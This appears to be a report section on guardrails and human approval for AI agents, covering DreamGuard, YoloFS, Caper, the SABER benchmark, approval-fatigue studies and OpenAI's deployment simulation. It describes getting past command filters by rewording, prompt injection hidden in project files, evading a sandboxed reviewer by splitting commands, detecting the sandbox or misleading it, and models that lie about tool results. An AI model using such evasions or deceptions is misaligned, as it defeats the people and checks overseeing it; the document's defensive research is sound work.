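Filters that search command text for dangerous words have the same weakness. For example, an agent that may not run the delete command `rm` can delete the same file with a line of Python. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found that such a filter contributed to the problem in 52 of them.

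A guardrail that evaluates a command by its effects must first determine those effects. It can either predict them or run the command in an environment where it can undo the result.

### Predicting the effects

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that predicts the effect of each action before the agent takes it. The guardrail receives the task instruction, the history of the agent's actions and their results, and the proposed action. A language model converts this text into numbers, and a much smaller neural network keeps a running summary of the task so far. The network uses the summary and the proposed action to predict what the summary will be after the action. It doesn't write the prediction out as text, so a person cannot read it.

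DreamGuard derives two scores from the predicted state. The hazard score, *h*, estimates whether this action would itself cause harm. The prefix-risk score estimates whether the run is heading towards harm. It is meant for cases like an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and later creates a public link to that folder. Each step looks routine, but the last one exposes confidential data. DreamGuard combines *h* with two running averages of the prefix-risk score into an overall score, *S*, which is high if any of the three is high. The decision is

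- block if *h* ≥ λ₁,
- otherwise hold if *S* ≥ λ₂,
- otherwise pass.

Both "block" and "hold" stop the action before it runs. "Hold" covers cases where the evidence is weak or has built up over several steps.

Lin and colleagues set the thresholds using safe runs. For λ₂, they take the highest value of *S* in each run, sort these values, and choose a cut-off that only a small share of safe runs would reach. With 99 safe runs and a target of 5% false alarms, the cut-off is the 95th-lowest value. This keeps false alarms near the target only if later runs resemble the ones used to set the cut-off.

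| Benchmark | Unsafe runs interrupted | Safe runs interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% |

The first row looks much better than the others because Lin and colleagues trained DreamGuard and set its thresholds on other runs from SafetyDrift. They kept those thresholds for the remaining benchmarks, and on AgentDojo the guardrail interrupted nearly three in ten safe runs. The SafetyDrift test also seems small. All its reported false-positive rates are multiples of 1/27, so 3.7% probably means one false alarm in 27 safe runs. A company using DreamGuard would have to set the thresholds again on its own agent's runs.

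Lin and colleagues also attached DreamGuard to a working agent, GPT-5.1. With DreamGuard, the agent achieved a safety rate of 72.9% and kept task utility at 90.4%, a better combination than with any of the other guardrails they compared.

On ASSE-Security, DreamGuard's prediction step mainly reduces false positives. When Lin and colleagues removed it and scored the current state instead, the share of unsafe runs caught fell only from 77.2% to 76.1%, but the false-positive rate rose from 9.8% to 25.4%.

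DreamGuard still could not reliably solve the Makefile problem. If the agent has not opened the Makefile, the guardrail's inputs are the same in both projects, so it has no basis for giving them different scores.

### Acting first and undoing later

Running a command avoids having to predict what it will do. In 2024, Patil, Zhang and colleagues proposed GoEx, which lets an agent's actions run and relies on undo mechanisms and limits on possible damage. According to *Shall We Approve?*, a person checks the result afterwards.

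Zhong and colleagues apply a similar idea to files with YoloFS, a file system for Linux. When an agent changes or deletes a file, YoloFS puts the change in a staging area and leaves the original untouched. The agent's later commands work with the changed version. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and gives the agent a list of the files the command created, changed or deleted. The agent can return to any earlier snapshot. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes, and only the user can commit or discard them.

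Staging does not protect secrets such as passwords, because reading a file cannot be undone. YoloFS therefore also has access rules for individual files and folders, and it can pause a command to prompt the user about a particular file. The user's answer can become a rule that applies to all later commands, however the agent words them.

Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly damages files. Claude Code on its own let the damage happen in 10 tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the remaining 3, it mistook the damage for part of the job. For example, a deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original. The agent noted the deletion but treated it as normal. The user could still have rejected the change, but only by spotting it in the final review.

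YoloFS also interrupted users less often. On 112 simple file tasks, Claude Code needed the user 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it. Its success rate was 99% with YoloFS and 98% without it.

### How Caper reviews a command after running it

In YoloFS, the agent that ran the command is also the first to judge the result. Caper, the system presented in *Shall We Approve?*, has a separate reviewer judge the result before the changes become permanent.

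The agent works in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and no network access. When the agent proposes a shell command, Caper saves a snapshot of the container and runs the command inside it, up to a time limit. It holds back the output so the agent cannot react to it yet. Meanwhile, a tracing program records the requests that the command and every program it starts make to the operating system, such as requests to open a file or connect to a server.

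Caper condenses this record into a short report, typically from 62.5 KB to 0.9 KB. The report lists lasting changes to files, attempted network connections and any text the command printed, along with the files the responsible process had read beforehand. For small text files, it includes the changed lines. It also lists every successful read of a protected file, such as one containing passwords, even if the command did nothing else. It leaves out the passwords themselves and lists which events it omitted.

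The reviewer is a language model that receives the user's task, the conversation so far, the command and the report, and answers "allow" or "block" with a short reason. It is instructed not to obey any orders in this material and not to treat the absence of a visible effect as proof of safety.

If the reviewer allows the command, Caper keeps the changed container and passes the output to the agent, so the command does not have to run again. If the reviewer blocks it, Caper discards the container, starts a new one from the snapshot and gives the agent the reason, so it can look for a safer way.

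For `make clean && make`, the report would list a deleted folder of build artifacts in one project and deleted source code in the other, so the reviewer could tell the two cases apart. In one recorded run, a user asked for a database migration with `make migrate`, a command that also deletes three tables. Claude Code's auto mode allowed the command. Caper's report showed the database file shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB, and the reviewer blocked it. The agent then read the underlying script, backed up the database and ran only the migration.

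### The SABER and YoloFS-Ext benchmarks

The main test of Caper uses *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 716 coding tasks in small software projects. In 289 of them, a project file or a tool's output contains malicious instructions. In another 186, there is no attacker, but the agent can choose a dangerous method, such as resetting a whole database when a small change would do. In the remaining 241, the request sounds reasonable, but something in the project, such as a note in a README file, shows that carrying it out directly would be unsafe.

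Fixed rules check the agent's commands and the changes they made. A language model can flag harms that the rules missed, but it cannot overrule the rules. Of 13 models, Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest rate of harmful runs, at 54.7%, and DeepSeek-R1 the highest, at 84.7%. These rates exclude runs in which the model failed at the task or refused it without good reason. The average rate was 70.1% for tasks with malicious instructions and 68.3% for those without an attacker. The average was highest, at 82.5%, when the project contained warnings, so the agents either missed the warnings or did not act on them.

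The Caper experiment used the 682 SABER tasks that need only shell commands. The researchers also corrected SABER's rules, which had produced false alarms, such as when they treated a search for the word "scp" in a file as a use of the file-transfer program `scp`. Changing a benchmark's scoring risks favoring one's own system, but Caper ranked first under both sets of rules. Under the original rules, its harm rate was 9.0%, compared with 16.0% for the best existing system.

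The second benchmark, YoloFS-Ext, extends the hidden-damage tasks of Zhong and colleagues. It has 102 dangerous tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that does its job but also deletes or overwrites a file it should leave alone. The tool is a readable script, a Makefile, a chain of scripts or a compiled program without source code. Each dangerous task has a harmless version with the same request, command and files except for the tool's code, so blocking the tool in the harmless version is always a mistake.

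### How Caper compared with other guardrails

The researchers compared Caper with six existing systems. CARE applies fixed rules to the command and sends unclear cases to a language model. TS-Guard, GPT-OSS Safeguard and Qwen3Guard are models trained to judge text or proposed actions. The other two are YoloFS and auto mode. The same agent, GLM-5.3-Flash, attempted each task once with each system.

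| Guardrail | Harm, SABER | Safe completion, SABER | Harm, YoloFS-Ext | Safe completion, YoloFS-Ext | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 57.4% | 71.6% | 17.6% | – |
| CARE | 15.0% | 47.9% | 69.6% | 15.7% | 2.0% |
| TS-Guard | 18.8% | 44.7% | 94.1% | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 18.6% | 53.1% | 62.7% | 18.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3Guard | 16.0% | 52.1% | 67.6% | 17.6% | 0.0% |
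| YoloFS | 21.2% | 54.1% | 35.3% | 22.5% | – |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 44.0% | 62.7% | 7.8% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 45.5% | 6.9% | 40.2% | 2.0% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 48.6% | 7.8% | 60.8% | 1.0% |

The 19.7% in the first row is far below the rates Hu and colleagues found, mainly because the agent is different. DeepSeek-V3.2, which appears in both studies, caused harm in 52.7% of tasks in the Caper experiment and 79.6% in the original one. Part of that gap arises because the original study, unlike the Caper experiment, excluded failed runs and needless refusals. Including them would lower its figure to about 69%.

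Caper's lead over auto mode on SABER is too large to be chance. The 95% interval for its harm rate is 5.0% to 9.1%, compared with 12.2% to 18.0% for auto mode. But auto mode was run with an OpenAI model as its reviewer, so its result does not measure the product that Anthropic sells. The fairest comparison uses the version of Caper that runs inside Claude Code, because it replaces auto mode's reviewer but keeps the same agent and reviewing model. That version reduced the harm rate by about a third on SABER, to 10.0%, and by almost nine tenths on YoloFS-Ext, to 6.9%.

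Caper turned most of the harmful runs on YoloFS-Ext into safely completed tasks, but on SABER it mostly turned them into failures. On SABER, harm fell by 13 percentage points and safely completed tasks fell by 9, while justified refusals and requests for clarification rose by 10. The share of runs that were neither harmful nor a safe outcome rose from about 14% to 25%. Caper blocked at least one command in 79% of SABER tasks, although only 20% ended in harm without a guardrail. SABER has no harmless twins, so nobody knows how many of these blocks were mistakes. The 1.0% false-positive rate comes only from YoloFS-Ext, where the hidden damage is easy to recognise once the reviewer has a list of changed files.

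Caper's advantage also depended on the kind of harm. In SABER tasks about tampering with code, it reduced the harm rate from 16.7% to 2.6%. In tasks about destroying data, its harm rate was 14.3%, no better than auto mode's 13.0%. A report can show that a command deleted records, but the reviewer still has to decide whether the user wanted them deleted.

TS-Guard worsened the results on YoloFS-Ext. It blocked 39% of all commands, but it blocked the harmful command in only 9% of dangerous tasks. Perhaps it stopped the agent from inspecting the tool before using it.

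YoloFS did badly partly because of how it was tested. The researchers reproduced its list of changes and its undo commands, but not its questions to the user, and they scored the files before any final review. The results therefore show how the agent performs alone. The agent reversed something in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and only 3 of those ended in harm, compared with 33 of the 36 tasks in which it reversed nothing. Letting an agent undo damage is a fairly good safeguard when the agent notices the damage, and Caper's separate reviewer helps when it does not.

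### Predicted and observed effects

Caper differs from the other systems in several ways, so the comparison does not show which part of Caper matters. To find out, the researchers changed what the reviewing model received and repeated the YoloFS-Ext tasks. In one version, the model first predicted the command's effects. It could read the working folder and follow references between files up to three levels deep, but could not read compiled programs.

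| Information for the reviewer | Harm | Safe completion | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 44.1% | 61.8% |
| The same, with predicted effects | 3.9% | 60.8% | 61.8% |
| The same, with observed effects | 7.8% | 60.8% | 1.0% |
| The same, with observed effects but no changed lines | 13.7% | 61.8% | 2.9% |

Predictions reduced harm at least as much as observations did. Harm occurred in 3.9% of tasks with predictions and 7.8% with observations, a difference of four tasks that could be chance. But predictions did not reduce how often the reviewer blocked the harmless twins. It still blocked 63 of 102, compared with one when it saw observed effects.

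The researchers' explanation is that the reviewer blocks an action when a prediction leaves it uncertain. This fits well with the results for twins whose tool was a compiled program, which the model could not read. The reviewer blocked all of them. But it also blocked 46% of the twins whose tool was a readable script, even though the model had access to every line. When the reviewer was given observed effects instead, it blocked none of the script twins.

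This finding is compatible with the DreamGuard result, where prediction did reduce false alarms. DreamGuard's predictions come from a network trained on earlier runs and feed directly into a calibrated score, while Caper's experiment asked a general language model to describe the effects and left the decision to a cautious reviewer. Neither study tested the other's system. ToolEmu uses a language model to simulate tools, so it relies on the same kind of prediction that failed in Caper's experiment.

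The changed lines matter mainly for overwritten files, since deletions are obvious without them. When the lines were left out, the report gave only a file's new size, and of the 51 overwriting tasks, the number that ended in harm rose from 3 to 10.

Reviewers sometimes did worse when they saw more of the conversation. A reviewer that saw the command and its observed effects, but neither the user's request nor the conversation, allowed harm in 1.0% of dangerous tasks and blocked no twins. With the full conversation, it allowed harm in 7.8% and blocked 1.0% of twins, possibly because the conversation can make the damage seem justified. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from auto mode's reviewer because of a similar concern. However, a reviewer that can't see the request can't tell when the user actually wants something deleted.

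The results still depend on the quality of the reviewer. When a weaker model was shown the observed effects, the share of blocked twins fell from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. The model seems to have approved more actions without getting better at recognising damage.

### Actions that cannot be rolled back

*POLAR* (2026) explains that in classical planning, an action is reversible if later actions can restore the state before it. Deleting a file from a container with a snapshot is reversible, but sending an email is not. *Revisable by Design* (2026) notes that each irreversible action permanently reduces the outcomes an agent can reach, however well it plans afterwards.

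Zhong and colleagues found that damage was at least partly permanent in 40% of the accident reports where they could tell whether recovery was possible. The share among all accidents may be lower, because people are probably more likely to report permanent losses than ones they quickly repaired.

Caper prevents outside effects during the trial. With the network off, the report can include the attempt to contact a server, but not what the server would have done. If the shop's agent ran a script that pays a refund, the preview would end with a failed connection. An operator could let the container download software packages, because a rollback removes those too, but could not let it make payments.

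One alternative is compensation, in which a second action makes up for the first. *POLAR* describes SagaLLM, which prepares a compensating action in advance for each step of a task and runs these actions in reverse order if the task fails. The shop could compensate for a wrong refund by charging the customer again, but that needs the customer's cooperation and leaves a trace on two bank statements.

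Another approach is to delay the outside effect. *Cordon* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) holds irreversible actions until it has checked the whole sequence of steps, and only then releases them. The shop could hold the refund and the email in a queue, compare both with the order, and send them together. Chen and colleagues report fewer irreversible failures, with modest delays. This approach is harder to use when the agent needs a real answer, such as the payment service's confirmation, before it can continue.

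Checking a whole sequence also addresses a gap in Caper. Because Caper checks one command at a time, an attacker could split a harmful change into commands that each look harmless. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) proposes committing or undoing the entire task as a unit. The task commits only if the result meets its conditions and breaks none of the system's rules.

Some harm begins only after the trial ends. A command might install a job that deletes files next week, and the report would list the new job but not the deletion. Caper's reviewer has instructions to look for such delayed actions. A program might also detect the sandbox, easily done if the network is missing, and behave well because of it. Or it might print text designed to mislead the reviewer. Neither benchmark includes an attacker who adapts to Caper in these ways, so Caper's low harm rates do not apply to such attacks.

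Caper also reviews only shell commands. It leaves direct file edits to the agent's own software because the changes are visible in the edit itself. An edit with visible changes can still be unsafe, as Ji and colleagues showed with files that control running systems.

### The cost of each preview

DreamGuard takes about 25 milliseconds per action, so users would hardly notice it. Caper's sandbox adds about half a second to an allowed command, mostly for the snapshot, and 1.5 seconds to a blocked one. The reviewer takes a median of 3.2 seconds per decision, and 5% of its decisions take more than 6.4 seconds. A SABER task needed about ten reviews, which adds up to roughly 40 seconds.

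Most of this overhead comes from having a language model review commands at all. Without the report, the same reviewer took a median of 3.3 seconds, and its slowest 5% of decisions took more than 11.4 seconds. Model fees followed the same pattern, at $0.006 per task without a guardrail, $0.017 with a reviewer that did not receive the effects, and $0.019 with Caper.

These measurements come from small projects, where a snapshot usually stored only a few hundred bytes of changes. If a command rewrites a large database, its changes could take longer to save and restore. YoloFS is built for larger workloads. In a test on the Linux kernel source code, it matched the speed of the ordinary file system except for an extra 3.5 seconds to commit more than 100,000 files.

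Previews are most useful for commands that run other code, because the text of such a command reveals the least about its effects. With the shop's refund tool, the order number and the amount determine what will happen. A rule at the enforcement point can check both in advance, so there is no need for a trial run, which could not include the payment anyway.

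## Experiments with people who approve agents' actions

When a permission policy refers a case to a person, as the shop's policy does with a €120 refund, the protection depends on that person answering correctly. Two experiments from August 2026 measured how often people refuse actions they should refuse. The rate was about 14% in one and about 60% in the other.

### One dangerous command in a coding session

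For a coding study, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor and had them work in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no damage. Anthropic then had auto mode, its model-based reviewer, judge the same commands.

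The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89.0%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, so the rest of the table can be calculated.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

People caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, or about 5%. Requiring both a person and auto mode to approve every command would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

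Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Anthropic calls this approval fatigue, meaning people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The decline could also have other causes. Anthropic does not report whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random, so the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been those who clicked through them fastest. Someone who has seen 50 harmless prompts also has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless.

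Anthropic doesn't list the commands or report how many harmless prompts the testers refused. Without the second figure, it is unclear how much of the 13.6% reflects recognition of danger, because some testers may have refused the command for the same reasons they occasionally refused harmless ones. Anthropic also sells auto mode and published the result to explain why it was making that mode the default. It still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The experiment supports that advice only if people review such changes much more carefully than the testers reviewed their prompts.

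### A simulated day with a personal assistant

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied people who do not work in software. The analysis covers 113 US residents who supervised an assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and purchases. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were needed for the tasks the participant had set and 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet. Each prompt described the action in plain language.

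The experiment compared three ways of giving permission. Under per-action approval, participants decided on all 18 actions. Under automatic review, a language model let some actions run and sent the others to the participant. In the third group, participants first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

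| Permission design | Participants | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-action approval | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| Automatic review | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| Standing rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than automatic review (3.2 to 25.8). The difference from automatic review was no longer statistically significant once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Yan also recruited some of the standing-rules group later, without random assignment. Among the original, randomly assigned participants, the differences were slightly larger, at 25.0 and 19.0 points, but only 16 of these participants had set standing rules.

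The rules protected so little because most of them left the decision to the participant. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 245 overreach actions in this group, "never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 run. The other 199 led to prompts, and participants approved 133 of them, which made up most of the 148 overreach actions that ran.

Of 35 participants, 23 set an "ask" rule for reading private information and only 10 set a "never" rule, although nothing they had requested required such access. A "never" rule would have blocked two overreach actions without interfering with their requests. Choosing "ask" was understandable because they did not know what would come up that day, but many then approved the actions. Before the task, participants had also judged examples of each kind of action. In 56 cases, a participant had answered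 "never" to an example but set an "ask" rule for its category, and in 24 of these cases the participant later approved the matching action.

Yan could not determine why people with standing rules approved more of what they were asked about. Perhaps setting rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risks. The rules did not reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent setting them. Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, so feeling in control is a poor guide to how much protection a permission system gives.

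In real use, standing rules would also depend on software to put each tool in the right category. Yan fixed the categories in advance for the experiment. In a separate test, a language model assigned them from the tools' descriptions, and 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have stopped got through.

### Where the two studies agree

Anthropic found that a reviewing model far outperformed people, whereas in Yan's study automatic review blocked slightly less overreach than people who decided everything themselves. The results differ because Anthropic's auto mode blocks actions, while Yan's model could only allow an action or pass it to the participant. The model passed the participants all 7 overreach actions and 3 of the 11 required ones, and they approved 46% of the overreach. If it had blocked those ten actions instead, no overreach would have run, but the assistant would also have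 failed to do three things the user wanted. Yan's model recognised overreach better than the participants did, at least for these seven actions.

The two studies' results for people still differ: people refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands in one, but 59.6% of the overreach under per-action approval in Yan's. The gap is even more surprising because the overreach was milder. Most people would object to a clearly dangerous command, but one example of overreach was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which 88% of those who decided every action approved and many may have been glad of.

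Session length explains little of the gap. Yan's participants answered at most 18 prompts, and the study took them about 11 minutes on average. Fatigue may explain why Anthropic's testers went from refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early in their sessions to refusing 5% later, but it can't explain why their early rate was already so far below 60%.

### How rare the dangerous action is

Yan's participants saw an overreach action every two or three prompts, while Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command per session, some of them after answering dozens of harmless prompts.

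Psychologists have studied for two decades how the rarity of targets affects people's ability to spot them, using tasks such as finding a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that trained radiologists and airport screeners also miss more targets when targets are rare, and that drivers notice fewer road hazards when hazards become rare.

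Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People may miss rare targets because they are less able to tell them from harmless items, or because they demand more evidence before reporting them. The analysis measured each separately. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence (a standardised effect of 1.80, 95% interval 1.46 to 2.14), but their ability to tell targets from harmless items did not reliably change. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. Smaller studies found larger effects, so including unpublished results might lower the average.

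The shift was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. Something similar arguably happens to a person who approves an agent's commands, because each command that runs without visible trouble confirms that approving it was correct.

A rough calculation suggests that rarity could explain most of the gap, but probably not all of it. Signal detection theory, the model behind these experiments, treats the evidence in each case as a draw from a bell curve and assumes that a person reports a target when the evidence exceeds a threshold. If the ability to recognise targets stays the same, a rise in misses from 7% to 30% means that the threshold rose by 0.95 standard deviations. The same shift would lower the refusal rate of Yan's participants from 59.6% to about 24%. The calculation assumes that judging a command works like searching an image, and nobody appears to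 have tested this by varying how often an agent's approval prompts are dangerous.

Yan's participants were no more likely to refuse overreach when it made up 7 of 10 prompts, under automatic review, than when it made up 7 of 18, under per-action approval. This is a weak hint that rarity doesn't affect refusals. But both shares are far higher than in Anthropic's study, so rarity may matter only when dangerous prompts are much scarcer.

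There is also some dispute about why people miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of rare targets to lapses of attention. If they are right, shorter review sessions might help. If people instead demand too much evidence before rejecting an action, a rested reviewer would still approve too many.

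### How readable the prompt is

A person can refuse a harmful action only if the approval prompt reveals the harm, and the text of a command often does not. Uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues analysed.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on readability. In its main example, a user lets an agent send an auditor summary totals only. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine, so the reviewer can recognise the problem only by connecting the file's origin with the user's restriction.

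Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 volunteers and gave each of them one of four kinds of prompt. Everyone judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16 s |
| The exact tool arguments as well | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23 s |
| Also the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 67.5% | 12.5% | 39 s |
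| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33 s |

The last prompt quoted the user's restriction and stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It left the judgement to the reviewer. From the first prompt to the last, refusals of unsafe requests rose by 31 points and refusals of harmless ones by 6, so greater suspicion alone does not explain the change. Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The benefit of arranging those facts around the consequence is uncertain. The adjusted estimate was a 7.9-point reduction in unsafe approvals, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Reviewers also took twice as long to answer the best prompt as the shortest one, which matters to someone who faces hundreds of prompts a day.

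The experiment therefore provides direct evidence that readability affects how well people judge requests. Readability probably also explains part of the gap between the two August studies, since "Read your private messages" is easier to judge than a line of shell code. But even with the least informative prompt in this experiment, people refused 45% of unsafe requests, while Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6%, even though their commands were supposedly easy to recognize as dangerous. Poor wording alone is unlikely to have caused a rate that low.

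### What reviewers have to lose and what else they are doing

People might guard their own files more carefully than a vendor's test project. Neither study can settle this, because participants in both had nothing to lose. Yan's script, however, referred to "your" bank account and "your" messages, which may have encouraged participants to act as if the property were theirs. Their refusal rate of 60% shows that people can refuse often even without real stakes.

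In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, a study of visual search, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal, but rarity influenced them more than reward did. This is indirect evidence that owners might do better than hired testers but still miss a lot. Auto mode also did better than manual approval in Anthropic's comparison of flagged real sessions, where users had their own work at stake. But those users had chosen how to work, so the difference may reflect the people and their tasks.

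The two groups also had different jobs. Yan told participants that their task was to make decisions while the assistant worked, whereas Anthropic's testers had coding to do, and the prompts interrupted it. No experiment on approval prompts has isolated this difference, but a study of finished code suggests that it matters. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers each completed six tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed its checks in two, and passed them despite a hidden defect in two.

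The programmers fixed only 28 of 71 hidden defects. In 79% of the tasks where they left the defect unfixed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Two-thirds of the tasks began with defective code, so these results cannot be explained by defects being rare. The programmers knew that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code, but many still seem to have treated it as enough. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on the others.

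A visible failure made people more alert, but apparently not for long. The programmers caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and the tasks varied in difficulty, although the gap remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for that.

### What an approval step can be credited with

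The best available estimate is that a person who reviews a long series of routine prompts, where danger is rare, stops between 5% and 17% of dangerous actions. That estimate comes from one company's experiment and could be too low for people who care about the files at risk, but a deployer with no measurements of its own should not assume a much higher rate.

People review agents' actions much better when they get few prompts, a large share of the actions are questionable, the prompt states the consequences and reviewing is their only task. In the experiments that came close to these conditions, people refused between 54% and 76% of unsafe or unauthorised actions, which makes their review a useful but incomplete second barrier.

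The shop's refund policy already creates some of these conditions, because it sends the employee only valid refunds above €50 and decides the rest by rule. The prompt should show the order, the customer's complaint and the amount side by side. Once the employee approves a refund, the software must issue exactly that refund and ask again if the amount or recipient changes.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) similarly argues for treating a reviewer's attention as limited. It argues that a guard that sends a person hundreds of approval requests can be less safe than one that sends five, even though it provides more oversight. This result comes from a model of a reviewer who tires, not from a test with people, but it is consistent with the decline among Anthropic's testers.

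Attackers could exploit the same weakness. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind anticipate attacks that wear reviewers down with prompts or show them harmless-looking summaries. None of the experiments included an attacker who tried to exhaust the reviewer, so even the higher refusal rates may not hold against one.

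An approval can also show the agent what the user wants, which matters because most of auto mode's known misses were mistakes about consent. Someone who approves the call to the airport may simply want it made. But a quick click doesn't always reflect what a person wants. In Yan's study, about 75% of decisions under per-action approval matched the preferences the same people had stated a few minutes earlier.

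A company that relies on human approval can measure how well the approval process works. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that if approvals are a formality, the agent is in practice more autonomous than its settings suggest. It recommends recording how long reviewers take, how often they reject or edit a proposal, and whether they notice deliberately wrong proposals, which the software blocks from taking effect. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also proposes planting known errors in an agent's output. Anthropic's experiment was a large test of this kind, and the shop could run a small one by occasionally asking an employee to approve a refund for an item that arrived intact.

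Planted cases might also keep reviewers alert, because they make bad proposals less rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier study that tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, including slower responses and pairs of searchers. The only one that worked was inserting short bursts with many targets and telling people how they had done. It also increased false alarms, so the shop should expect its employees to refuse more legitimate refunds. The shop would also need many planted cases to learn much about any one employee. If someone refuses 8 out of 10 planted cases, the 95% interval for their true refusal rate is 44% to 97%.

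## Forecasts made before release and checked afterwards

An approval step that stops half of an agent's bad refunds may be good enough if the agent proposes one a year, but not if it proposes ten a day. Tests on hand-picked cases do not measure how often the agent will propose them. OpenAI's deployment simulation takes its cases from past use and forecasts a rate that OpenAI can compare with the real one after release. Most of the evidence concerns ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI has also applied the method to agents, but has checked those forecasts much less thoroughly.

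### How the replay works

Williams and colleagues cut off past conversations after a randomly chosen user message and had the new model write the next reply. Because the sample is random, a type of request that makes up 2% of real use also makes up about 2% of the replayed requests.

An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has defined yet. The researchers add any important ones to their list of categories and finalise the grading instructions for each category. A language model, GPT-5 Thinking, applies these instructions to the last reply in each conversation. If it flags 20 replies in 100,000 for a category, the forecast for that category is 20 per 100,000.

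After release, the same grader applies the same instructions to real conversations. If it misses half of all lies then, it probably missed about half before release too. An accurate forecast therefore shows that the method predicted the grader's count, but the count itself may still be wrong.

Replaying one reply per conversation leaves out how users respond to the new model, but replaying several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates in preliminary experiments.

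### Forecasts for three releases

The tests used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with four models: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 only as a source of conversations to replay and made forecasts for the other three. They made the GPT-5.4 forecasts without knowing the outcomes, and the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 forecasts in hindsight. They left out business accounts, Codex, conversations with attached files, and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

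Eleven of the 20 categories of misbehaviour cover content that OpenAI forbids, such as harassment. The other nine mostly cover deception, such as lying about what a tool returned. In one of these nine, calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something.

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One was OpenAI's existing test on hard prompts (real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave), which covers only nine of the forbidden-content categories. The other was to assume that every rate would be the same as the previous model's.

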